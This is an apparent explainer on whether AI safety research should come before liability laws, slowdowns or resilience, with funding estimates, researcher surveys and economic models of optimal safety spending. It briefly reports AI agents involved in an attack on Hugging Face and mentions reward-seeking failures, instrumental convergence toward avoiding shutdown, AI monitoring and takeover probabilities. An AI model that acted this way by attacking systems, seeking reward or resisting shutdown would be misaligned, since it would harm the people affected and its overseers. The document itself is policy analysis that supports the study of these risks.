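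Grants are only one way to correct the market. If the law made the lab in the example pay for half of the $1 billion in harm, developing the method would become profitable without a grant. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests requiring labs to insure each other through a mutual company, which would in effect force them into a joint venture on safety research. Liability has its own difficulties, including how to decide who should pay when an autonomous system causes harm. But someone who believes that markets underfund safety research could reasonably campaign for a liability law instead of donating to a laboratory.

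### 5. Research can start without an agreement

A lab can hire more safety researchers whatever its rivals do, but if it slows down alone, it may fall behind. *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, describes companies and countries as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down by themselves.

Agreements to slow AI development are hard to reach. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks such an agreement could be even harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin thinks the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Agreements can also fail after they are signed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a country could continue development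 in secret, and that a new government may abandon what the last one promised. A 2023 American order required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government, but the requirement disappeared when the administration changed.

Safety research doesn't need an international agreement, which is a strong reason to start it before one exists. This also favours research over an international slowdown, but hardly at all over resilience or national laws, which don't need an agreement either. A hospital can prepare for a pandemic on its own, and a single country can require safety tests from the labs on its territory. That country doesn't need its rivals' consent, though fear of foreign competition may make it reluctant, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* recognises.

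Research may also need cooperation later. Independent researchers need access to frontier models, which the labs control. If someone discovers a safer training method that is slower or more expensive, a lab that adopts it will face the same competitive pressure as a lab that slows down.

*Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* is unusual in comparing research and a slowdown directly. It treats progress on alignment as proportional to the time available and to the square root of the number of trained experts:

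$$\text{progress} \approx T \times \sqrt{N} \times P$$

Here *T* is the time before superintelligence arrives, *N* is the number of trained experts, and *P* is their average productivity. Progress grows with the square root of *N*, so doubling the number of experts multiplies it by about 1.4. A slowdown that doubled the time available would multiply progress by 2. If new people used that time to train, the number of experts might double too, making progress about 2.8 times as great. To achieve the same result through funding alone, the field would need eight times as many experts.

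By this calculation, time is worth more than money, but the essay still supports asking for money, on the grounds that this would probably meet less resistance. It estimates that a ten-year delay would cost the big technology companies about $5 trillion, while increasing alignment spending eightfold would bring it from $0.2 billion to $1.6 billion a year.

The model's weakest part is the square root, which is a guess. If doubling the number of experts multiplied progress by only 1.2, matching the slowdown would take about 28 times as many experts instead of eight. The model also assumes that eight times the money will buy eight times the expertise, which is doubtful while skilled people are scarce. The spending figures are also out of date. Coefficient Giving's planned commitments for 2026 alone exceed half of the $1.6 billion, so money for safety research has been easier to get than a slowdown.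 Safety research is therefore a sensible place to start, but the next dollar or hour of campaigning might still do more good elsewhere.

### 6. Laws and slowdowns depend on research

A law that requires labs to use safe methods has little effect if nobody knows which methods are safe. A pause that produces no new knowledge only postpones the danger. Slowing down may itself require research. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* think the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace AI development, and they ask the American government to support an international effort to develop them. They want the option of a slowdown partly to gain time for security measures and stronger oversight. Similarly, the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, proposes delaying superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

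But some laws don't require this knowledge. A liability law leaves each lab to work out how to avoid causing harm. A ban on building superintelligence doesn't require anyone to know how to build it safely, although lifting the ban would. The premise is most convincing for laws that prescribe particular safety measures and for slowdowns meant to be temporary.

The need for safety research doesn't by itself justify putting it ahead of laws. Research may need laws just as much, because labs can ignore what researchers discover. Suppose researchers know how to prevent 50% of serious failures, and labs apply that knowledge 20% of the time. This prevents 10% of serious failures. If more research raises the share that researchers know how to prevent to 60%, the total rises to 12%. If a law instead gets labs to apply the existing knowledge 30% of the time, the total rises to 15%. In this example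 the law prevents more failures, even though it would prevent none without the research.

The recent incidents that Bengio and colleagues consider preventable happened because of a lack of incentives, not a lack of methods. For failures like reward-seeking, which have no agreed solution, lack of knowledge is a greater obstacle. Whether research should come first may therefore vary by failure, and it also depends on how well laws, slowdowns and defences work in practice.

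### Changing the order of inventions

Many supporters of safety research also appeal to differential technological development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced this idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing power over its future. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could affect how fast different technologies develop and perhaps "the sequence in which feasible technologies are developed and implemented" (quoted in the forum post *Differential technological development*). He proposed to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies.

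If a dangerous AI system is ten years away and a reliable way to control it is twelve years away, people would have to live with the system for two years without protection. Speeding up the safety work or delaying the system by three years would put the protection first. Speeding up both by a year would leave the two-year gap unchanged.

Bostrom returned to the subject in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he wrote that people can influence when and in what circumstances a technology appears by "turning funding spigots on or off". A grant for interpretability research is one example. This supports growing safety research relative to capability research, but it does not favour research over a slowdown, because Bostrom also proposed slowing dangerous technologies. According to *Differential progress*, he offered the idea as an alternative to slowing down technology as a whole. Slowing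 only the dangerous technologies is consistent with that. His doubts about permanent bans do not count against a ten-year delay, and laws and public opinion can reduce a technology's commercial potential.

Bostrom's proposal to speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones assumes that people can tell the two apart and advance one without the other. This is easier with vaccines and engineered viruses than with AI, because AI safety researchers often need capable models to study, and their results may help people build more capable ones. The proposal also assumes that those who want to change the order of inventions have enough influence to do so. A few philanthropists may greatly speed up a small field like interpretability, but they can do little to slow capability research funded by companies with much larger budgets. In practice, donors have therefore found it easier to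 speed up protection than to slow down dangerous technologies.

### What AI researchers think

In the largest survey to ask AI researchers about the priority of safety research, about 70% said society should prioritise it more than it does now, slightly up from 2022 (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In October 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues invited people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. Of those with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) took part. Each person answered only some of the questions, and 1,329 answered this one.

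The question defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI rather than improving its capabilities. Its examples included interpretability and research on existential risks, but also policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI. Some respondents saw a version that added work on bias, but their answers did not differ significantly. The 70% therefore supported something broader than the technical research discussed here.

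With 1,329 answers, chance alone would move the result by only two or three percentage points. A bigger worry is that the people who replied may differ from those who did not. Grace and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by keeping the invitation vague and offering a $50 reward, and they found no sign of a large bias. But at least one prominent researcher, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, did not take part because of the questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions that told respondents to assume that machines would eventually be able to outperform people at every task. The question about prioritising safety research did not include this assumption, so his criticism applies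 less to it.

The survey's probabilities are less dependable than the 70%. Grace and colleagues asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is part of the first, so it can't be more likely.

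The survey also cannot show that safety research should come first, because respondents did not compare it with laws or stronger defences. The closest comparison is with slowing AI progress. Respondents chose the rate of progress that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future: 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. If they were similar to the people who answered the question about safety research, at least a third of researchers wanted more safety research without wanting slower progress. Safety research had much wider support than a slowdown, which fits the premise that research is easier to start.

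Surveyed AI researchers did not generally think alignment was more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Still, 54% called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems.

AI researchers are well placed to judge whether technical problems remain unsolved, but they have no special knowledge of treaties or liability law. They may also benefit from research funding. In the survey, "currently" meant 2023, before the recent growth in safety budgets, so the same people might answer differently now. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey, mentions another round in 2024 in its *FAQ*, with results still to come.

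*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 people with machine-learning experience, including safety researchers. Of these, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Evidently, people can support taking the risks seriously without knowing much about the theory behind them.

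A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The team concluded that most were not focused on existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* This is compatible with the 5% median, because someone can consider a catastrophe possible and still worry more about something else. Tech Brew (2025) reports that about four in ten of the researchers opposed developing AI as fast as possible, while 29% supported it.

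Opinion may have moved further towards a slowdown since the incidents of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The question was worded differently in 2023, so the rise from 35% may exaggerate the change. But if most researchers now favour a slowdown, the relative ease of agreeing on safety research is a weaker reason to prioritise it than it was in 2023.

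## How much is spent on safety research, and how much on capabilities?

Donors gave about $9 million for AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. The main philanthropic funders expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026, or 200 times as much. But capability research has grown too, and nobody publishes full spending figures for either. Estimates of safety's share range from 0.01% to 6%, mostly because they measure different things.

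### Donors

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest donor and plans to give $1 billion or more in 2026. It gave over $400 million in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours. Coefficient supplied that figure privately and is 80,000 Hours' main funder, so the estimate is not independent. However, Coefficient's publicly listed grants for 2025 total roughly the same amount.

Not all of this money pays for technical research. The examples of "AI safety" work that 80,000 Hours gives include a campaign that stopped a moratorium on American state AI laws, and it uses the term more broadly than Coefficient did when reporting $168 million for 2024. Some of the apparent jump between 2024 and 2025 may therefore come from counting more kinds of work.

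Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, is the next largest funder and is on course to direct about $350 million in 2026, up from about $60 million in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, made no AI safety grants in 2025 but may make about $250 million in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss non-profit, plans about $100 million. The others, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, expect to give $30 million or less each. Together with Coefficient, these funders account for the $1.8 billion expected in 2026, up from about $550 million in 2025.

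The 2026 total is a forecast and could easily be wrong by a few hundred million dollars. Longview's figure assumes that the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is a guess at how much of a planned $1 billion for all causes will go to AI safety. A little of the money is also counted twice, because large funders give to smaller ones that make their own grants.

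Despite this growth, 80,000 Hours thinks donors had given less than $5 billion to AI safety in total by mid-2026. It bases this partly on Coefficient's record of over $6 billion in grants, more than half of which went to other causes. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts Coefficient's giving since 2014 at more than $8 billion, so the $5 billion upper limit may be a little low.

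### Governments

Government spending is harder to add up, partly because the public bodies involved do policy work as well as research. The clearest figure comes from Britain, where the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into a programme called Safeguarded AI, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The whole programme costs roughly $80 million, less than a tenth of what Coefficient plans to spend in 2026. The programme's mathematicians and computer scientists are developing precise descriptions of how a system behaves, and proofs that an AI controlling the system will keep to its specification. Part of this is arguably resilience work, since the stated aim is to use AI agents to verify critical computer and physical systems.

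Staff numbers give some idea of the scale of other public bodies. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimates that Britain's AI Security Institute has about 25 people in governance and 50 in technical safety work, which makes it the largest technical group on McAleese's list, ahead of Anthropic. The institute also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project. McAleese lists 50 people at the EU's AI Office and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, all under governance.

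### Research inside the labs

Frontier labs may well spend more on safety research than donors do, but they disclose very little about it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how labs divide their compute, and gives some of the company's own figures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026.

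A small share of a large budget can be a lot of money. If a lab spent $10 billion a year on research compute, 6% would be $600 million, more than all the donors above gave in 2025. But the 6% is one company's estimate for a single week, under its own definition of safety work, and it leaves out salaries. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. Until other labs publish theirs, outsiders can't tell whether 6% is typical.

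Labs also spend money on running AI safely, which is different from research. In August 2026 OpenAI said its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to the compute it needs (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). This compute is used to monitor agents at work, and most of it probably produces no new knowledge about how to make them safer. A lab that included monitoring in its safety budget would appear to spend far more on safety than one that did not.

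### How many people do the work?

McAleese estimates that the equivalent of 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. The estimates for 2022 were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. To get these numbers, McAleese searched for safety organisations with Google and an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated the number of relevant staff at each.

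The list has small errors. Apart Research, for example, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. More seriously, the method mostly finds people at organisations that describe their work as AI safety. One reader objected that many academics work on safety without using the label, and McAleese agreed that the count leaves people out. The list also overcounts in places. A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the governance of very powerful AI. The omissions probably matter more. *Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki article, cites an 80,000 Hours estimate that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks once labs and universities are included.

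Counts of lab staff differ even more. McAleese lists 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 200 safety staff there for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026). Across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Olson counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. Mentat objects that Olson never defines safety work. The count might include people who test products or enforce rules against misuse, which would explain much of the difference from McAleese. The 11,000 presumably includes salespeople and lawyers, so safety's share of research staff alone would be higher.

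Headcounts are also a poor guide to spending. According to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the non-profit FAR.AI secured over $30 million in commitments in 2025, when it had 15 researchers. That is over $2 million per researcher, far more than a researcher costs. FAR.AI planned to use the money to double its research team, train more than 20 fellows a year and hold more workshops.

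### Working out a ratio

A ratio of safety to capability spending needs a figure for capabilities. One convenient public number is the revenue of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, which was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Four such quarters would come to about $463 billion. In billions of dollars, the ratio is then:

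$$\frac{\text{expected donations}}{\text{Nvidia's revenue over a year}} = \frac{1.8}{4 \times 115.8} \approx \frac{1}{260}$$

Neither figure is an exact measure of research spending. Many of Nvidia's chips go to companies that don't build frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. The labs also use much of their own compute to answer customers' questions. The $1.8 billion for safety includes policy work but leaves out government spending and the labs' own research.

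The table corrects for these one at a time. It puts the frontier labs' share of chips at half, in line with Epoch AI's upper limit. It also uses half for the share of the labs' compute that goes to research, which is only a round number, and for the share of donors' money that goes to technical work, which is close to McAleese's split of staff. The last row applies Anthropic's 6% to every lab.

| Calculation | Safety | Capabilities | Ratio |
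|---|---|---|---|
| Donations against all of Nvidia's revenue | $1.8 billion | $463 billion | 1 to 260 |
| Count only chips used by frontier labs | $1.8 billion | $232 billion | 1 to 130 |
| Leave out chips that serve customers | $1.8 billion | $116 billion | 1 to 64 |
| Leave out donations for policy work | $0.9 billion | $116 billion | 1 to 130 |
| Move 6% of the labs' research compute to safety | $7.8 billion | $109 billion | 1 to 14 |

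The last step makes the biggest difference because it adds about $7 billion of undocumented safety spending. If the labs devoted 1% of their research compute to safety instead of 6%, the final ratio would be about 1 to 56.

Nvidia's revenue leaves out rival chips, such as those Google designs for itself, as well as electricity, buildings and researchers' salaries. Including these would raise the figure for capabilities. Epoch AI also expected the leading labs' share of the world's compute to grow, so one half may now be too low an estimate. Capability research probably gets tens of times as much money as safety research, and possibly more than a hundred times as much.

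### Why published ratios differ so much

Longterm Wiki's *Safety Research & Resources* gives the ratio of safety to capabilities spending as 1 to 10,000 and estimates safety spending at $150 million to $400 million a year. Together these figures imply that the world spends $1.5 trillion to $4 trillion a year on capabilities, or three to nine times Nvidia's revenue. That is too high for any ordinary definition of capabilities research. The ratio appears in a summary that a language model wrote, and it shouldn't be given much weight.

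A ratio of safety to capabilities spending can mislead when the two figures cover different things. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to buying roughly $800 billion of compute. That is about 4,800 times Coefficient's $168 million in grants for 2024, but it compares one year of one donor's grants with many years of one company's purchases, much of which will serve paying customers.

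The gap is far smaller in figures from inside the labs. Anthropic's 6% of research compute means a ratio of about 1 to 16, and Bloomberg's staff count means about 1 to 28. The first leaves out the chips that serve customers and the second counts people instead of money, so both could be right even if the 1 to 260 ratio is too. Donations more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, so comparing 2025 donations with 2026 chip spending makes safety look over three times as neglected as it is.

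Changes over time in the ratio of safety to capabilities spending would be more informative than its level in any one year, if both kinds of spending were measured the same way each year. Labs could make this possible by regularly publishing how they divide their compute, though those figures wouldn't settle what the right division is.

### Donors whose wealth comes from AI

Much of the next growth in safety funding may come from people who made their money in AI. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to Pollard. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. It matches employees' gifts of shares, and roughly half of employees take part, Olson of Axios reports. The OpenAI Foundation's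 26% stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion in October.

*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $37 billion to $100 billion a year from Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Both projections cover charity of every kind. If 5% of the $40 billion went to AI safety, it would add $2 billion a year and more than double what donors now give to the field.

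It's far from certain that 5% will. Anthropic says that its safety and interpretability research will stay inside the company, and that the fund is meant for other giving, such as dealing with AI's effects on jobs. Employees may prefer global health or animal welfare. Many of them can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and pledges can take much longer to become grants, if they ever do. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy quoted by Pollard, thinks that few technology executives have managed to "empty the safe".

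### Conflicts of interest

A donor who owns shares in an AI lab gains when the lab does well. Such a donor may be happy to pay for research that makes AI more reliable, but less keen on a law that would cut the lab's profits. This can affect which projects get money even if everyone acts in good faith.

Anthropic says it won't use its public benefit fund's shares for lobbying or political giving. The rule is sensible, since people would have good reason to distrust a company that lobbied through a charitable fund. But it means the fund can pay for safety research but not for a campaign for stricter AI laws. As more of the money comes from AI companies, research could be funded ahead of other responses for reasons unrelated to how well it works.

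One counterexample is Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He supports liability laws, off-switches and speed limits for AI, although Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's wealth depends on AI.

Conflicts of interest can also affect those who check the labs. Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face, is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient, according to Stan. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz founded Coefficient, and Moskovitz was an early investor in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. The couple moved their Anthropic stake to a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. This removes the most obvious motive for bias, but the non-profit still has more to give away when Anthropic does well. There's no sign that any of this influenced the investigation.

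One remedy is to take money from many sources. FAR.AI names five principal supporters and argues that having several protects its independence, although one of them is a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Another remedy is to set rules for assessors. In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its safety work from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists procedures including disclosure of conflicts of interest, cool-off periods and a way to settle disputes. Such procedures can address an individual assessor's job prospects or investments, but not the whole field's dependence on fortunes made in AI.

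### What if AI valuations fall?

Chen asked people who know the field how likely the frontier labs are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One of them said that Claude, Anthropic's model, had put the chance at 10%, but that their own guess would have been higher. Both estimates are guesses, but an 80% fall would cut the Anthropic founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion, and the OpenAI Foundation's stake from $130 billion to $26 billion.

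Safety groups have lost a major donor before. Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire, was a leading backer of effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's early funding, until his FTX exchange collapsed. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for fraud. The movement was still recovering in August 2026, according to *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy* (Dina, 2026). Many charities concluded that they shouldn't rely on one funder. Having several funders helps less here, because funders who all hold AI shares would lose money at the same time.

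One of Chen's respondents suggested that this might not matter much, because money for safety would be worth less after a crash. If share prices fell because AI progress had stalled, the research would be less urgent. But prices could also fall because of a price war or, in Chen's example, because a government shut down one lab in favour of another. Labs would then go on building more capable systems while many safety researchers lost their funding. Funders could reduce that risk by selling some of their shares early and keeping several years of grants in cash.

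## How much would it be worth spending?

Donors expect to give about $1.8 billion for AI safety in 2026. To judge whether such a budget is large enough, economists compare the cost of reducing a risk with the value of the lives it threatens. Charles Jones, of Stanford's business school, makes this comparison in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025) and concludes that America should probably spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

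### The simple sum

American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The figure comes from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to save an average of one life. By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

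The $100,000 is a total. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or 5% to 6% of GDP.

Jones compares this with Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of Americans. People stayed at home and businesses closed, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Jones claims that societies will give up a lot to avoid a risk of this size, but not that 4% was the right amount.

The simple sum assumes that the money would remove the whole risk. Jones's model drops that assumption.

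### The model

A typical person has an income *y* and divides it between consumption *c* and spending *x* on reducing the risk. At the end of a period of about ten years, a catastrophe kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to make this total as large as possible:

$$u(c) + (1-\delta(x))\,\beta V, \qquad \text{where } c + x = y$$

Here *u*(*c*) is the utility, or satisfaction, from present consumption. *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life if there is no catastrophe, and β is a discount factor slightly below 1, because people value the future a little less than the present.

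Spending is at the right level when the last dollar would do the same amount of good as consumption. Jones rearranges that condition into a product of three factors:

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times \frac{\beta V}{u'(c)\,c}$$

On the left, *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and 1 − *s* is the share left for consumption. The first factor on the right, η, is the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The second, δ, is the risk itself. The third is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. Dividing by *u*′(*c*), the utility of one more dollar of consumption, converts utility into dollars.

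For a quick estimate, Jones supposes that the risk is 1% and that 1% more spending would lower it by 0.01% of its level, an elasticity (η) of 0.01. A $10 million life is worth about 180 times average annual consumption of $56,000. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so people should spend about 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk.

In reality, effectiveness changes as spending grows, so the full model needs a formula for how the risk responds:

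$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x}$$

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. *N* people each spend *x*, and α sets how quickly the risk falls as they spend more. Jones sets α by choosing a more intuitive quantity, ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending one whole year's GDP would eliminate.

| Assumption | Baseline | Range in simulations |
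|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove, φ | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of that removed by one year's GDP, ξ | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives, *T* | 10 | 5 to 20 |

Jones also assumes that a given gain in consumption matters less to people as they get richer, and he gives no weight to future generations.

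### The results

Under the baseline assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about 1.6 years' worth of GDP in total. Each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk that is left, so about a third of the removable risk would remain. The total risk would fall from 1% to 0.67%.

| Change from the baseline | Best annual spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
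| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can mean a smaller budget. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, people can stop spending sooner.

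The baseline of 15.8% is much higher than the quick estimate of 1.8% because of effectiveness. At the baseline solution η is 0.275, so spending is more than 27 times as effective in the formula as in the quick estimate. The other two factors are smaller than in the quick estimate.

To allow for uncertainty, Jones drew 10 million combinations of assumptions at random from the ranges above. Spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and spending was zero in only 13% of the simulations.

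The detailed results come from a March 2025 draft, and Jones's August 2025 slides repeat its baseline assumptions and simulation results. In the published chapter's abstract, Jones makes the same main claims, that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified and that at least 1% is justified in most of the scenarios. In the draft's conclusion, Jones attributes the figure of "more than 8%" to the baseline assumptions, but it is the average across simulations.

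### When the answer is zero

It is best to spend nothing if even the first dollar does less good than consumption. In Jones's approximation, that happens when

$$\xi \times T \times \text{WTP} < 1$$

Willingness to pay (WTP) is the value of eliminating all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. After ten years, a typical 40-year-old has fewer years left to lose, so Jones lowers the value of life from 180 years of consumption to about 120. Half of a 1% risk is removable, so WTP is 0.5 × 1% × 120 = 0.6. The left side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1.

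If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the left side would be 0.3 and it would be worth spending nothing. The same would be true if the risk stayed at 1% but either the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were five times smaller, which would make the left side 0.6. The third of simulations that gave zero mostly combined a low risk with spending that did little to reduce it.

### A problem with the baseline answer

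Jones's figures are inconsistent. According to his slides, spending a whole year's GDP in the baseline case would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. If a life is valued at $10 million, that reduction is worth $25,000 a person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 a person. The first dollars do more good than later ones, but even the first $850 a person would buy a reduction worth only about $350, so on these figures it is not worth spending anything.

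The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model counts ten years of spending when calculating how far the risk falls, but it measures the value of life in years of consumption, so people in effect pay for only one of the ten years. Jones's equations reproduce his 15.8% only with this mismatch. If costs and benefits cover the same ten years, the left side of the zero condition drops from 3 to 0.3, and the baseline answer is zero.

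There is still a case for spending. At a risk of 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the optimal spending in the corrected model would be about 8% of GDP. At a risk of 1%, it would be about 5% if one future generation were also counted. The quick estimate would fall from 1.8% to 0.18%, which for the United States is still about $56 billion a year, about 30 times what donors expect to give in 2026. But the case now depends much more on how large the risk is and how effective the spending is, and a selfish generation facing a 1% risk might reasonably decline to pay.

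### What the money would buy

Jones's model estimates how much it is worth spending to reduce the risk by any means, and its equations don't treat research separately. His slides suggest slowing down while investing in safety research, or concentrating on narrow AI, for example in medicine. He comes closest to singling out research in a closing question about whether to tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research. The 4% of GDP lost to Covid-19 was mostly lost economic activity, which resembles the cost of a slowdown more than a research budget.

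Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York raises a related difficulty in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. Jones takes AI development as given and asks how much to spend on making AI safer, but most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how AI develops.

The research field is currently too small to use the sums in question. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, put 1% of America's GDP at more than $310 billion a year. That is over $500 million for each of the roughly 600 people McAleese counted in technical safety work in 2025. Most of a budget that large would have to go to something other than research, at least at first. The model can therefore support spending more in total without showing that research is the best use of the money.

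### Growiec and Prettner on alignment research

In the 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, first published in 2025, the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner conclude that there is "an alarming underinvestment" in safety and alignment research.

They divide the route to catastrophe into four probabilities. The first, *p*₁, is the chance that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people arrives within a given time. If it does, *p*₂ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions. If it takes over, *p*₃ is the chance that its goals are misaligned from the start. Otherwise, *p*₄ is the chance that its goals go wrong later and people cannot correct them. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is then

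$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

If all four are 50%, the result is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner, who don't claim to know the right values, show that different guesses can reproduce the figures that well-known people have given, from under 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to over 95% for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

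They then imagine a planner who wants people to be as well off as possible over time. An AI takeover would make the economy grow far faster than the 1.75% a year it would grow otherwise, but everyone might die. According to the newsletter Faster, Please!, the 2025 version finds that a planner with realistic attitudes to risk would accept a chance of extinction only if it were below 1 in 100,000. It also finds that even people who worried much less about risk would give up over 90% of all consumption to eliminate that chance.

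A simplified example shows how such extreme answers can arise. Suppose people consume 100 times what they need to survive, and utility is 1 − 1/*C*, where *C* is consumption as a multiple of that minimum. This is one of the cases Growiec and Prettner consider. Giving up 90% of their consumption would lower utility only from 0.99 to 0.90, because luxuries add little. Extinction would reduce it to zero, so a 10% chance of extinction lowers expected utility by 0.099, slightly more than the 0.09 lost by giving up 90% of consumption.

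How much it would be worth spending depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In an earlier model, Jones found that people might accept a 33% chance of extinction in return for growth of 10% a year if that value declined slowly. If it declined faster, they would accept 2% or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing diseases, even cautious people might accept 25%, because they would otherwise face a greater risk of dying from something else.

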